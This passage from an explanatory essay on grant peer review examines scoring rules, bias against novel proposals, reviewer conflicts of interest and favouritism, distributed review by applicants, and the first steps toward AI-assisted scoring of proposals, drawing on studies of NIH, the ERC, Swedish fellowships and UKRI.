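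With that cut-off, a single 6 rules out a proposal even if the other two reviewers give it the best score, 1. A single 1 does not guarantee a grant, since two 4s alongside it give an average of 3.0. This imbalance arises when a funder can afford only the best-scored proposals, because the cut-off is then close to the good end of the scale, where critics can move the average much further than admirers can. If the cut-off were 7.5, a single 1 would guarantee a grant.

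A lone critic matters less in a full NIH panel, where one 6 added to twenty scores of 2 raises the average by only 0.2. But the scores of the three assigned readers largely determine whether the panel discusses the application. The average is unfair to a proposal that divides reviewers if the critic simply disliked an unfamiliar idea, but not if the critic was the only one to notice that the experiment cannot work.

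### Whether reviewers mark down novel ideas

An American medical school let researchers test this while it was awarding seed money for work on endocrine disease (hormone disorders). For *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues recruited 142 of the school's scientists as reviewers, some of them specialists in the disease and others from unrelated fields. They randomly assigned each reviewer 15 of the 150 short proposals, for a total of 2,130 scores, or about 14 per proposal. Reviewers scored each proposal's likely impact from 1 to 10 (best) without knowing who had written it or who else was reviewing it.

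To measure novelty, the researchers had a librarian label each proposal with standard medical keywords, about 12 on average. They calculated what share of its keyword pairs had never appeared together in the published literature. A straight-line fit put the most novel proposal about 2.7 points below the least novel, after allowing for the topic, the applicant's publication record and features such as length. But a little novelty raised scores, and the penalty came mostly from the most novel fifth of proposals.

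The estimate uses only 689 of the 2,130 scores, because the researchers had the necessary background data for only some of the school's own applicants. At 14 scores per proposal, that is about 50 proposals, so the most novel fifth may have been about ten, which makes the estimate less certain. The researchers also could not assign novelty at random, and they accepted that very novel proposals might be worth less on average, in which case the low marks would not reflect excessive caution.

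Boudreau and colleagues favour another explanation. Experts understand a proposal through what they know about the existing field. That knowledge is an unreliable guide to ideas beyond the field, so they misjudge them. Averaging more reviewers' scores would not help if they all make the same mistake.

The researchers have firmer evidence on how reviewers treat their own specialties, because proposals were assigned to reviewers at random. Reviewers gave lower marks to proposals closer to their own work. The gap between the closest and the most distant reviewers was about one point, compared with a standard deviation of 2.6 points across all scores. The researchers think specialists notice more flaws. They doubt professional rivalry explains the lower marks, because almost every reviewer's scores fell steadily as proposals got closer to their own work, and the drop was no greater for novel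 proposals.

A funder that sends one proposal to three specialists and another to three generalists may therefore lower the first proposal's score by up to one point. When Boudreau and colleagues re-ranked the 150 proposals using only the scores of the closest experts, proposals moved an average of 32 places. Some of that movement would have happened with any smaller group of reviewers.

Reviewers scored novel proposals lower than ordinary ones but disagreed about both to the same degree. This is a problem for reformers who hope to find novel ideas by looking for disagreement among reviewers.

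### What happens when reviewers see one another's scores

Reviewers usually learn what their colleagues think before they settle on a final score. Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2021), in *Conservatism Gets Funded*, tested how this changes scores in two grant competitions run by an American medical school, one for computing solutions to health problems and one for research on the microbes that live in the body. In total, 369 reviewers scored 97 proposals. The researchers showed most reviewers invented scores, supposedly from other reviewers, after they had entered their own, then let them revise.

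Higher scores were better in both competitions. Reviewers who saw scores lower than their own dropped theirs by about 0.76 of a point, relative to those who saw scores similar to their own. Reviewers who saw higher scores raised theirs by only about 0.45. In a small comparison group that saw no other scores, no reviewers changed theirs.

In the second competition, reviewers also explained their decisions. After seeing lower marks, 85% of those who gave reasons wrote about the proposal itself, often pointing out weaknesses they had missed. After seeing higher marks, 74% did so, and more of the others said that they trusted their own judgment or lacked expertise. Reviewers who learn that their colleagues were harsher seem to look again for weaknesses.

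The imbalance is less certain than those averages imply. Reviewers who first gave a very high score could see only lower or similar ones, and those who first gave a very low score only higher or similar ones. Lane and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on middling first scores, where chance alone decided what a reviewer saw. In the simplest version, reviewers lowered their scores by 0.63 and raised them by 0.56, a difference well within the margin of error. The gap widened again, to 0.91 against 0.51, when the researchers compared each reviewer with himself or herself. Criticism probably does influence reviewers more than praise, but the size of the difference depends on the method.

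To estimate the effect on funding, Lane and colleagues used the 160 reviews in which the invented scores happened to match the real colleagues' scores. Reviewers lowered their scores in 40 of these reviews, raised them in 14 and left them unchanged in 106. With the revised scores, 40% of the original winners in each competition would have lost their awards. Sharing scores can therefore change who wins, but the study did not measure the risk of any project, so it does not show that sharing favours safe ones. Lane and colleagues infer that it does from the idea that risky proposals have more visible weaknesses for a critic to find. This is plausible, and it fits the earlier finding that scores after panel discussion end up nearer to the worse of the early marks.

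### The European Research Council

A funder might try to avoid conservatism by telling its panels to take risks. The European Union set up the European Research Council (ERC) in 2007 with a mission to fund "high risk/high gain" research. Its grants last five years and are worth up to €2.5 million. Panels of 12 to 16 scientists choose the winners, and members of the ERC's governing council remind each panel of the mission when it first meets.

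*Do Funding Agencies Select and Enable Risky Research* (Veugelers, Wang and Stephan, 2022) examined about 10,000 applications from the ERC's first seven years. Veugelers had sat on the council for several years. The researchers could not see the proposals or the scores, so they looked at applicants' earlier papers. They counted an applicant's record as novel if at least one paper from the previous five years was among the 1% most novel in its field. A paper was novel if its reference list combined journals that no earlier paper had cited together, and more novel if those journals covered distant subjects.

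Applicants with a record of novel work were less likely to win a grant. This was true even among those who had written a paper in the most-cited 1% of their field. The difference was larger for early-career applicants than for established ones.

The label is crude. An applicant with the average 18 recent papers would have about a one-in-six chance of getting it if novel papers were distributed at random. The label also describes the applicant's past, and someone with an adventurous record may have sent the ERC a cautious proposal. The journal version of the study, *Do funding agencies select and enable novel research* (Veugelers, Wang and Stephan, 2025), has "novel" in its title in place of "risky", which more accurately describes what the study measured.

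Still, the ERC evidence gives some reason to doubt that novel work deserves its lower marks. Earlier research by Wang and others found that novel papers are more likely than ordinary ones to be barely cited, but also more likely to be highly cited. Novel work is therefore riskier but, at least by citations, more valuable on average. The comparison somewhat overstates its value, because it leaves out novel projects that failed so badly they never produced a paper.

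Panels may mark down novel proposals because they have too much to read. In the first stage, each ERC panel assessed between 100 and 200 shortened applications, and about a fifth went through. Veugelers and colleagues expect that members relied on quick signals such as journal prestige and recent citations. Novel papers tend to appear in less prestigious journals and take longer to collect citations. Many of those citations come from other fields, while the ERC's panels are organised by discipline. Science|Business' *Funder has not lived up to its aim to back "high risk" proposals* highlighted this point about overloaded panels taking short cuts.

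A reply in Science|Business praised the study's rigour but defended the panels, listing successes such as a prototype quantum internet that ERC grantees had started. These examples show that the ERC has funded some bold work, but not whether the applicants it rejected would have done more of it.

Studies of other funders mostly agree with the ERC result. *Does It Pay to Do Novel Science* (2021), by Ayoubi, Pezzoni and Visentin, found that scientists with novel records were more likely than others to apply to a Swiss programme for breakthrough research, but received lower ratings and fewer grants. Veugelers and colleagues also cite a study of 18,000 Australian proposals in which the chance of funding fell as proposals spanned more distant disciplines. In a French programme, by contrast, scientists with novel records applied more often and did no better than others, so reviewers there seem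 to have been indifferent to novelty rather than biased against it.

Li and Agha found that the best-scored NIH grants led to the most top-cited papers, which is harder to explain if panels are generally averse to breakthroughs. Panels can evidently recognise some exceptional work, although the data exclude any exceptional ideas that panels rejected.

### Whether scientists dislike disputed projects

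Funders often explain cautious panels by saying that scientists themselves are cautious. *Choose Your Moments* (Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader, 2023) tested this by asking NIH-funded biomedical researchers to act as funders. In the main experiment, 313 researchers each ranked four sets of four projects. Each project had the title and abstract of a real grant, along with 30 invented reviewer scores and their average and spread.

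The average score mattered most. A project whose average was one standard deviation better was 18 percentage points more likely to be chosen, from a baseline of 33%. But among projects with the same average, the scientists preferred those that reviewers disagreed about. A one-standard-deviation increase in the variance of the scores raised the chance of being chosen by 1.8 percentage points. The scientists would accept an average score 0.1 points worse in return for one extra unit of variance.

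By that exchange rate, they would fund the proposal that scored 1, 1 and 6 over the one that scored 2, 2 and 3. The variances are 8.3 and 0.3, so the first proposal's extra variance is worth about 0.8 points, more than the 0.33 points by which its average is worse. The rate comes from sets of 30 scores, so it is only a rough guide for sets of three.

Disagreement about a project appealed more to scientists whose own work was closer to it, and hardly mattered to those furthest away. But in the medical-school experiment, experts closer to a proposal gave it lower marks. These findings are compatible, because a specialist may find more flaws in a proposal and still understand better than an outsider why good scientists would disagree about it.

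Carson and colleagues found that replacing a middling score with the worst possible one hurt a project about as much as replacing it with the best possible one helped. Lane's reviewers reacted more strongly to criticism than to praise, but they had already committed to a score that colleagues might think too lenient. Carson's participants had no score of their own to defend, so they could weigh praise and criticism more evenly.

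These are stated preferences from people with nothing at stake, and only 9% of the scientists invited to the two experiments completed them. The experiments also don't show that disputed projects turn out better, which outsiders cannot check without NIH's confidential scores. But the results suggest that some of the conservatism people attribute to scientists comes from the funder ranking proposals by their average score.

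### Scarce money and the funder's own criteria

Defenders of panels reply that funders make reviewers cautious. Francis Collins, a former director of NIH, said that peer review's tendency to conservatism "invariably worsens when funding is very tight". Carson and colleagues tested his claim in a second experiment. They asked 250 scientists to choose four projects out of ten, then to drop one because of a budget cut, and then to say which they would add if the budget grew. The project they dropped tended to have more disputed scores than the ones they kept, but they did not favour disputed projects when the budget grew. If funders behave the same way, budget cuts hurt unusual research more than budget increases help it.

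The criteria can also count against risky proposals. NIH asks its reviewers to score feasibility, and for years their marks for method dominated the final score. A reviewer who marks down project B under those rules is doing her job. The ERC's founding statement encouraged high-risk proposals, but it also made scientific excellence the "sole selection criterion", and one panel member advised applicants not to "forget the feasibility aspects". Reviewers told to value both risk and excellence must decide for themselves how much failure to tolerate.

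Not all the evidence fits this defence. The medical school asked its reviewers only about impact, and they still gave the most novel proposals low scores. NSF once ran a programme for exploratory, high-risk work in which programme officers made awards without outside review. Veugelers and colleagues cite an evaluation that found officers routinely spent only a small part of the money available, although several of the projects they funded had transformative results. Neither peer reviewers nor a shortage of money can explain this underspending. A possible reason is that officers have to account for the failures they fund, while nobody learns about the successes they turn down.

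Applicants may also adapt to what funders reward. Early-career researchers who failed in the ERC's second round went on to publish less novel work than before. Veugelers and colleagues cautiously suggest that these researchers had learned that funders do not reward risk and were preparing to apply again. If many scientists do this, a funder that compares the novelty of its winners and losers will underestimate its own influence, because some of the boldest proposals are never submitted.

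### Changing how scores count

The simplest remedy is to keep the panel and use more of the information in its scores. Carson and colleagues estimate that a ranking based on their participants' preference for variance would change 4 to 6% of funded projects, or about 10% if it followed the preferences of the closest experts. They suggest that a funder could approximate such a ranking by using the spread of scores only to break ties.

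A tie-break is safer than a formula that rewards variance directly, because under such a formula a harsher mark can help a proposal. Applying the exchange rate to the divided proposal, with the usual sample variance, gives an adjusted score of 1.83. If the critic changes his 6 to a 9, the adjusted score improves to 1.53. NIH's program officers could already use the tie-break, since they see the assigned readers' separate marks.

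Another option is the "golden ticket", which lets one reviewer guarantee funding for a proposal whatever the others think. Several foundations have tried it. Under this rule, either of the two reviewers who gave the divided proposal a 1 could get it funded. Advocates have proposed giving NIH's program officers a similar power.

There is little evidence for golden tickets. Their main justification is that bad scores count for too much, but Carson's participants did not give bad scores too much weight. They also did not favor projects that split reviewers into two camps. A ticket also helps only if a reviewer loves the proposal. If reviewers give novel proposals lower marks without disagreeing more about them, as they did at the medical school, a novel proposal is less likely than an ordinary one to have a reviewer who loves it.

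Wang concluded from the rejected conference papers that funding the runners-up works better than a golden ticket, which lets a single reviewer guarantee a grant. A reviewer who champions a proposal may have more to offer when judging a plan than when judging a finished paper. But a golden ticket gives a reviewer who is the applicant's friend more power to help than one vote in twenty would.

Others want to change how panels review proposals. A policy brief on the Research Council of Norway's website recommends more varied panels, lighter workloads and teaching panellists about the bias against novelty. Boudreau and colleagues suggest giving reviewers a computed measure of each proposal's novelty. Lighter workloads would address the short cuts that Veugelers and colleagues suspect reviewers take at the ERC. The case for teaching is weaker, because controlled trials have found little evidence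 that reviewer training in general helps.

Funders lack a direct comparison of decision rules that follows the projects to their results. Carson and colleagues thought a large comparison at NIH would be politically infeasible, but in 2023 they noted that the economists Chiara Franzoni and Paula Stephan were running a related experiment with the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a Danish funder of medical research.

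### Letting program directors choose

Some agencies give the decision to one person. The US energy department's agency for high-risk technology, ARPA-E, asks outside experts to score proposals but lets its program directors depart from the ranking. Using the agency's internal records, Anna Goldstein and Michael Kearney found that directors preferred proposals on which the experts disagreed, especially if at least one expert rated the proposal highly. In actual funding decisions, the directors did roughly what Carson's scientists said they would do. The study doesn't show whether the disputed projects produced more than those everybody liked.

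The contrast between ARPA-E and NSF's exploratory programme suggests that discretion alone does not make staff bold. ARPA-E hires its directors to build portfolios of risky technology and would have little reason to keep one who spent nothing, whereas NSF's officers were running exploratory grants alongside their ordinary ones. Program staff at NIH have a mixed record when they depart from panels' judgments. They picked less promising fellows than the panels did, according to Ginther and Heggeness, but Li and Agha's data suggest that the few poorly scored research grants they chose to fund turned out well.

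### Funding people for longer

A funder can also stop asking whether a particular project will work. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a large American charity, funds selected biomedical researchers for seven years and gives little weight to preliminary data, the early results that applicants elsewhere use to show a project is feasible. Leslie Vosshall, a neuroscientist who later became HHMI's chief scientific officer, has said that her successful application proposed something bold and new with no preliminary data.

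In 2011, Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso compared HHMI's investigators with similar scientists on NIH grants. Veugelers and colleagues report that the HHMI group used more novel keywords in their papers and produced more hits and more flops. This is some of the best evidence on risk, because the researchers looked at the spread of outcomes instead of inferring risk from novelty or reviewers' disagreement. An agency that wanted more hits would have to accept more flops too.

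The study could not determine what caused the difference. HHMI may have been good at picking researchers who would have taken risks anyway, or its long grants and patience with early failure may have changed how those researchers worked.

ERC grants are also long and generous, so they offer a partial test of the second explanation. Veugelers and colleagues compared how winners and rejected applicants changed over the five years after they applied. Established scientists who won a grant did not produce significantly more novel work than those who were rejected. Early-career winners did, but only compared with applicants rejected in the second round, and part of that gap arose because the rejected applicants became more cautious.

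Five years may be too short to see the effect of a new line of research, and established scientists often have other money to spend on risky work. HHMI investigators also know that the institute did not ask for early results, whereas young ERC grantees still have to win their next grant from panels that prefer a conventional record.

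## Conflicts of interest and favouritism among reviewers

A conflict of interest is a stake that could lead a reviewer to judge a proposal by her own interests instead of the funder's aims. A reviewer with a conflict can still be right. When a reviewer gives an unfamiliar idea a low score, the funder can't tell from the score whether she misjudged the idea or had something to gain from its rejection.

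### Kinds of conflict and the rules on recusal

A reviewer of the nerve-repair application would have a financial conflict of interest if she owned shares in a company that hopes to sell the treatment. An AI company would have one too if its system reviewed research on the company's products. The reviewer's conflict would be institutional if she worked at the applicant's university, which will take part of the grant for overheads, and personal if she had supervised his doctorate or were married to him. It would be intellectual if she had spent 20 years defending a theory that his experiment could overturn, even if she had never met him.

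NIH and NSF deal with most conflicts of interest by recusal, meaning the reviewer leaves the room and does not score the application. The federal regulation on NIH review, NIH's guidance to reviewers and NSF's conflict form for panellists set out when a reviewer must recuse herself.

| Kind of conflict | NIH | NSF |
|---|---|---|
| Financial | Any direct benefit from the application, or more than $10,000 a year from the applicant or the institution | Shares in the institution, or an honorarium from it in the past 12 months |
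| Institutional | A job at the applicant's institution | A job there, an application for one, or a seat on its board |
| Personal | Close relatives, and anyone she has worked with in the past three years | Relatives, her own doctoral supervisor or students at any time, and co-authors from the past 48 months |
| Intellectual | A long-standing scientific dispute with the applicant | No specific rule |

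Any time limit on past collaboration is arbitrary, and the agencies set different ones. A reviewer who last worked with an applicant three and a half years ago may score the application at NIH but not at NSF. NSF also asks panellists to disclose close friendships but relies on them to do so. Neither agency excludes a reviewer because a project threatens her theory or competes with her laboratory. NIH can also waive a real conflict when it has no other practical way to get the expertise.

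NIH has a stricter rule for applications from its panels' own members. Another panel reviews them, on the assumption that people who meet regularly may not be objective about one another. But when a member's close collaborator applies, only that member has to leave, and the rest of the panel scores the application.

### The Swedish fellowships

*Nepotism and sexism in peer-review* (Wennerås and Wold, 1997) suggests that this kind of recusal may not be enough. For their data, Wennerås and Wold, two biomedical researchers at Göteborg University, asked the Swedish Medical Research Council for its reviewers' scores on applications for postdoctoral fellowships. The council refused, but Sweden's constitution gives the public access to official documents, and in 1995 a court ruled that this included the scores.

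The council had 20 fellowships for 114 applicants and gave them to 16 of the 62 men (26%) and 4 of the 52 women (8%). Five reviewers scored each application from 0 to 4 on the applicant's competence, the method and the relevance of the research. The council multiplied each reviewer's three marks together and averaged the five products. Women scored between 5% and 10% lower than men on each criterion. Multiplying the marks widened the gap, so women's final scores were 19% lower than men's (13.8 against 17.0).

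The widest gap was in competence, where women averaged 2.21 and men 2.46. Wennerås and Wold therefore checked whether the women had weaker publication records, which they measured in six ways, such as by number of papers or citations. The best predictor of the competence mark was "total impact", the sum of the journal impact factors for all of an applicant's papers. A journal's impact factor is the average number of citations a paper there receives in a year. They then used a regression to estimate how the mark varied with total impact, sex, field, committee and several other factors.

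Among applicants with the same total impact, men received 0.21 points more for competence than women. Applicants with ties to a committee member received 0.22 points more than those without. The results were similar with two other measures of productivity. The tied member had not scored the application, so the extra points came from the other members.

The study became famous for finding that a woman had to be about two and a half times as productive as the average man to get the same competence mark. She needed 64 more impact points than a man, and the average applicant had 40. The ratio is so large partly because reviewers gave little credit for total impact. Each impact point added only 0.0033 to the mark, so an average record was worth about 0.13 points, and making up even a small gap took many impact points. The 0.21-point gap in marks is a better guide to the size of the disadvantage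 than the ratio.

The estimate for ties is less certain than it looks because only about 14 applicants had them, roughly 13% of the men and 12% of the women. As Wennerås and Wold noted, these applicants also had better publication records on average, and they may have had other merits that impact factors don't capture. Sandström and Thelwall (2026), who reused the same proposals to test AI systems in *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?*, say the panels also seem to have considered the applicant's host laboratory, though it was not a formal criterion. Applicants with ties to a committee member probably came from strong laboratories, so the 0.22 points may combine favouritism with a fair opinion of where the applicant worked.

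In 2008 Ulf Sandström and Martin Hällsten repeated the analysis on newer applications for Swedish medical research grants. They adjusted the scores for differences between committees and compared publication records within fields. The sex effect had reversed, with women scoring about 10% higher than comparable men. Applicants of either sex who had ties to a reviewer still had an advantage, scoring about 15% higher than those who did not. Studies of grant review and academic promotion in other countries have also found that evaluators favour collaborators and colleagues.

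### What later work says about the sex gap

In *Do women academics need to work 2.4 times harder to succeed?*, Sandström then returned to the 1994 applications. He reports that he could reproduce the original calculations, but that the sex effect largely disappeared once the model allowed for differences between committees and fields. Wennerås and Wold had included committee and field as factors, which adjusts for a committee that marks everyone harshly but still assumes that an impact point is worth the same everywhere. In social medicine, researchers often published in national journals that added little to total impact, and the committee may well have known that.

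An earlier record of the data, Sandström (2024), in *Reproducibility*, goes further, reporting several errors in the original dataset and a disadvantage for men after adjustment. With 114 applicants, a few decisions about how to compare fields can evidently change the result from a large bias against women to none, or to a bias against men. The 1997 study is therefore weak evidence about the size of any sex bias, even in Sweden at the time. Sandström's article does not mention the advantage of ties, so his criticism does not affect that finding.

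Larger and newer studies have mostly found small differences or none. For *Little race or gender bias in an experiment of initial review* (2019), Forscher, Cox and colleagues changed the investigators' names on NIH applications to suggest different sexes and races, then had scientists score the applications without knowing about the change. They found little race or gender bias in the scores. Williams, in *Study Finds No Race or Gender Bias in Grant Peer Review*, notes that the researchers thought bias might still enter at other steps, such as the panel's discussion.

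*Gender and Discipline Shape Length, Content and Tone of Grant Peer Review* (Müller, 2025) used machine learning to classify over 1.3 million sentences from 39,280 grant reviews in Switzerland. Reviewers wrote slightly more positively about women's proposals than about men's. Tone is only a rough guide to scores, since a reviewer can be polite about a proposal and still give it a low score.

The widest comparison is by the Research on Research Institute (RoRI), which analysed more than 70,000 applications to eight funders around the world. It found no clear evidence of a systematic sex difference in success rates, although women made up only 36% of applicants. RoRI also warned that equal success rates do not rule out bias. If universities hired a woman only when she was better than the men they hired, women's proposals would be better on average, and equal success rates would mean that reviewers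 had marked them down.

One result does resemble the Swedish gap in competence marks. Canada's health research funder divided its grants between two programmes, one asking reviewers to focus on the project and the other on the applicant. Holly Witteman and colleagues reported in 2019 that, after allowing for age and field, women's success rate was about one percentage point lower than men's in the first programme and about four points lower in the second. Reviewers may be fairer when they focus on the project. The women who applied to the second programme may also have had shorter CVs because of past inequality.

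The 1997 paper had consequences even if its estimate was wrong. *Equality for Granted* (Hensvik and Nilsson, 2025) estimates that after the disclosure, women's enrolment in biomedical doctorates rose by 10 percentage points relative to other fields, and that this increased research on women's health by 20% without reducing attention to men's health.

### How Li separated knowledge from favouritism

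A funder could guard against favouritism by excluding every reviewer with a link to an applicant, but it would lose many of the people who know the field best. Danielle Li, who later wrote the large study of NIH scores with Leila Agha, tried to measure that loss.

Li's 2013 draft *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* starts with a simple model in which a reviewer advises a committee whose alternative use of the money is worth U. If an application is unrelated to the reviewer's own work, she recommends it when she expects it to be worth more than U. If it is in her own area, she gets a personal benefit, B, from seeing it funded, so she recommends it when she expects it to be worth more than U − B. If U is 10 and B is 2, for example, she will recommend an application in her area that she thinks is worth 8.5. The committee loses by following that advice, but it gains from her ability to tell applications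 worth 5 from those worth 15. It should listen to her if B is small, but it does better to ignore her advice about her own area if B is too large.

Favouritism and knowledge have different effects on funding decisions, which is what allows Li to tell them apart. Favouritism helps all applicants in the reviewer's area, good or bad. Knowledge helps the good ones and hurts the bad ones. Leaving out the controls and the terms for the funding line, her regression is

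D = α₀ + α₁Q + α₂R + α₃(R × Q)

where D is 1 if NIH funded the application and 0 if it did not, Q is the application's quality, and R measures how many influential panel members work in the applicant's area. A positive α₂ indicates favouritism, because it raises the chance of funding whatever the quality. A positive α₃ indicates better information, because quality then counts for more when a reviewer knows the area.

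To take invented figures, suppose an unrelated application of average quality has a 25% chance of funding, and that each standard deviation above or below average raises or lowers that chance by 4 percentage points. For a related application, suppose the figures are 27% and 6 points. An application one standard deviation above average then has a 29% chance if it is unrelated and 33% if it is related. For one two standard deviations below average, the chances are 17% and 15%, so the weak applicant would do better with an unrelated panel.

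Application quality (Q) was hard to measure because rejected applications produce no grant-funded papers. But R01 applicants often include nearly finished work as preliminary results and publish it whether or not they get the grant. Li therefore looked for papers by the applicant that matched the application's title and appeared within a year of the review, too soon for the grant to have paid for them. She measured Q by the number of citations those papers later received.

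She counted a reviewer as related to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. Better scientists get more citations, so she could not simply compare applicants whom panel members had cited with those they had not. Panels have permanent members, who serve four-year terms, and temporary ones, who are called in when needed. The two groups had similar qualifications, but the permanent members had more influence. She therefore compared applicants in the same meeting who had been cited by the same total number of members but by different numbers of permanent ones. The online appendix to *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* supports this comparison by showing that applicants cited by two reviewers were of statistically similar quality whether the two were permanent, temporary or one of each.

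The draft covers 93,558 R01 applications from 1992 to 2005, about a quarter of which were funded. Each additional permanent member who had cited the applicant raised the chance of funding by 3.1%, the same effect as raising the application's quality by a quarter of a standard deviation. That would lift an average applicant's chance from 25% to just under 26%. Panels were also better at telling good applications from bad ones in their permanent members' areas, where the link between quality and funding was over 50% stronger. If NIH had treated these applicants as though no influential member knew their work, the research it funded would have earned 2 to 3% fewer citations and publications.

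In the published version of *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, Li (2017) concludes that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the harms of bias. The American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017) reports an estimated loss of around 3% from excluding close reviewers. A funder could reasonably accept that small loss for the sake of public trust.

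Li acknowledges that if scientists tend to cite well-connected colleagues regardless of merit, citations share the panel's bias and make favouritism look like good judgment. But citations are also a noisy measure of quality, which could hide some of what reviewers know. Her measure also describes work the applicant had almost finished. A reviewer who had heard the results at a conference would appear to have excellent judgment, though she might be no better than a stranger at judging the experiments still to come.

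NIH's rules already removed recent collaborators and colleagues from the same institution, so Li's result is mainly about people who work on similar problems and know each other's papers. It is a good reason not to extend recusal to intellectual ties. The study is sometimes used as an argument against recusal in general, but it is much weaker evidence for letting an applicant's co-author vote.

Li's finding also seems to conflict with the medical-school experiment, in which reviewers gave lower marks to proposals closer to their own work. Krisch's *Tough Crowd* reported a similar pattern from a 2016 study by Stephen Gallo and colleagues, in which the reviewers who knew the field best often gave the harshest critiques. But the medical school hid the applicants' names, and NIH does not. Reviewers may judge familiar ideas harshly but still favour people they know. Li also observed only the panel's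 decision, so a specialist could give a middling score and still persuade the others that the topic matters. Li quotes an NIH reviewer whose speciality was neurotoxicology: "if you're not doing neurotoxicology, you're not doing interesting science".

Citations to funded work also leave out the people whom favouritism discourages. In Love's *When the Experts Are Biased*, Li asks whether a researcher who expects bias against her field or institution will put as much effort into good research or a good application. Some students may never enter a field that seems closed to outsiders. This loss could be larger than 3%, but nobody has measured it.

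### Conflicts that reviewers do not declare

Recusal also depends on someone noticing the conflict. In 2015 Gallo and two co-authors examined the conflicts found when panels reviewed 282 biomedical applications for the American Institute of Biological Sciences, which runs reviews for other funders. Reviewers had declared 35% of the conflicts, and the institute's staff found the other 65% by comparing reviewers' CVs with the application documents. Most of the conflicts were institutional or collaborative. None was directly financial, which the researchers put down to the basic nature of the science.

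They suggested that reviewers may not report a conflict if they see no risk in it. Someone who was the ninth author on a paper with the applicant may have forgotten it. Searching CVs doesn't reveal friendships, feuds or a race to publish the same result, so the true share of conflicts that go undeclared is probably higher.

Some breaches are deliberate. In August 2018 Francis Collins, then director of NIH, told the institutions it funds in a letter that some peer reviewers had shared confidential information from grant applications with others, including foreign entities, or had tried to influence funding decisions. In April 2019 the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston moved to dismiss three scientists after NIH raised concerns that included breaches of confidentiality in peer review. A leak can harm the applicant even if every score is fair, because a competitor can start the experiment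 first.

The best-described collusion comes from computer science conferences, which use peer review to choose papers. In 2021 Michael Littman described rings of authors who told one another the titles of their anonymous submissions, volunteered to review them and gave them high marks. Such rings are easy to organise because these conferences let reviewers bid for the papers they want. Grant agencies usually have their own staff assign reviewers, so members of a ring would be less likely to receive one another's applications.

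But applicants can still influence who reviews them. In the years Li studied, NIH applicants usually knew the names of a panel's permanent members, could request a panel and generally got their first choice. A scientist could therefore ask for a suitable panel that included a close collaborator. The rules would require the collaborator to leave the room, but if the Swedish results hold elsewhere, the application would still benefit. Collusion in grant review is less well documented, but this is weak evidence that it is rare, because most funders keep the scores secret.

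### When every reviewer is a competitor

In distributed peer review, which the Volkswagen Foundation tried, applicants review each other's proposals, so every reviewer gains a little whenever a rival loses. Applicants may also lack the eminence funders look for in panellists. The advantage is that the supply of reviewers grows with the number of applications. Sandström and Thelwall say that about nine in ten people UKRI asks for a review decline, whereas an applicant who wants to stay in the competition has to accept.

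An applicant could gain less by unfairly marking down rivals in a large call than in a small one. Suppose 100 proposals compete for 20 grants and each applicant scores ten others. An applicant who does not know her rank has a 20% chance of a grant, and about two of the proposals she scores would otherwise win. If she could eliminate both, the grants would go to the proposals ranked 21st and 22nd, which would raise her chance to about 22%. Her actual gain would be smaller, because hers is only one of ten marks on each proposal. If ten proposals compete for two grants and each applicant scores five, eliminating every likely winner she scores would raise her chance from 20% to about 31%, and her mark would be one of five rather than one of ten.

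People may cheat even when the gain is small. Stefano Balietti and colleagues (2016) had participants make computer-drawn faces and judge one another's for an online exhibition. When the participants competed for rewards, they reviewed more strategically, and their verdicts became less fair and less consistent. Grant competitions are very different, and their applicants may have more professional conscience but also much more to lose.

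Funders can remove applicants' motive to mark down rivals by splitting them into two groups, each with its own share of the grants, and having each group score only the other's proposals. An applicant's scores then cannot affect her own chance of a grant. However, the best proposals may not divide evenly between the groups. If a funder randomly splits 100 proposals into two groups with ten grants each, one or two of the 20 grants will typically go to a proposal from outside the best 20. That loss is small given how little reviewers agree about which proposals are the best 20.

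NSF took a different approach in a 2013 pilot for research on sensors. Each applicant ranked seven other proposals, and those whose rankings came close to the other reviewers' received a small bonus for their own proposal. This penalizes sabotage, because a reviewer who ranks an excellent proposal last will stand out. It also penalizes a reviewer who is alone in seeing the value of an unusual idea. Reviewers do best by guessing what the others will say, which would make already cautious panels even more cautious.

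Neither design stops friends from helping each other. Random assignment prevents this fairly well in a large call. If each of 100 proposals gets ten reviews, an applicant has about a one-in-ten chance of reviewing a friend's proposal, and the chance that both review each other's is about one in a hundred. But funders want reviewers who understand the proposal, so they match by subject, which makes friends and rivals more likely to review each other. There are also far more possible conflicts to check. The Volkswagen trial had 323 reviewers and 140 proposals, which makes about 45,000 pairs, compared with 1,120 for its eight-person panel. Software can search publication records for co-authors on that scale, but it will miss the same conflicts that staff miss.

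The trials so far show that the method is workable. The European Southern Observatory, which allocates time on its telescopes in Chile, had 172 volunteers each score eight proposals alongside its usual panels, and the results were broadly similar. But the scores did not decide who got telescope time, so the volunteers had no reason to cheat. At Volkswagen, the small overlap between the applicants' and the panel's choices could reflect sabotage or the kind of disagreement that also occurs between ordinary panels.

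UKRI (2026) announced in September that it would increase its use of distributed review for suitable high-volume calls, as one of eight measures taking effect from October. It cited "promising trials" by two of its research councils, the Economic and Social Research Council and the Biotechnology and Biological Sciences Research Council. That is UKRI's assessment of its own scheme. A stronger test would randomly assign some applicants to score their direct competitors and others to score proposals in a separate pool, then compare the marks. If the first group scored more harshly, the difference would show how much self-interest affects the marks.

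Applicants have least to gain from marking rivals down in large calls, so UKRI has chosen the right place to expand review by applicants. Another of its eight measures may create conflicts that are harder to see. When UKRI expects too many bids, it will limit how many some institutions can submit (Salmon, 2026, *The challenges of grant assessment reform*). Universities will then have to choose among their own staff, and the people choosing will be the applicants' colleagues, heads of department and rivals for promotion. UKRI's rules would normally keep such people from assessing a proposal. An earlier review that UKRI commissioned noted the risk of extra bias and anecdotal evidence that universities have less experience of running a selection.

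## How well AI systems score grant proposals

One of UKRI's eight measures is to explore AI-assisted assessment. An AI reviewer is a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to follow written instructions, that scores or comments on proposals. It has no grants or former students of its own that could bias its scores, and it is always available. These advantages don't show that its scores are good. Outsiders have rarely been able to check, because funders keep rejected proposals and reviewers' marks confidential. The first sizeable test on recent proposals appeared only in September 2026.

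### How researchers make a model review

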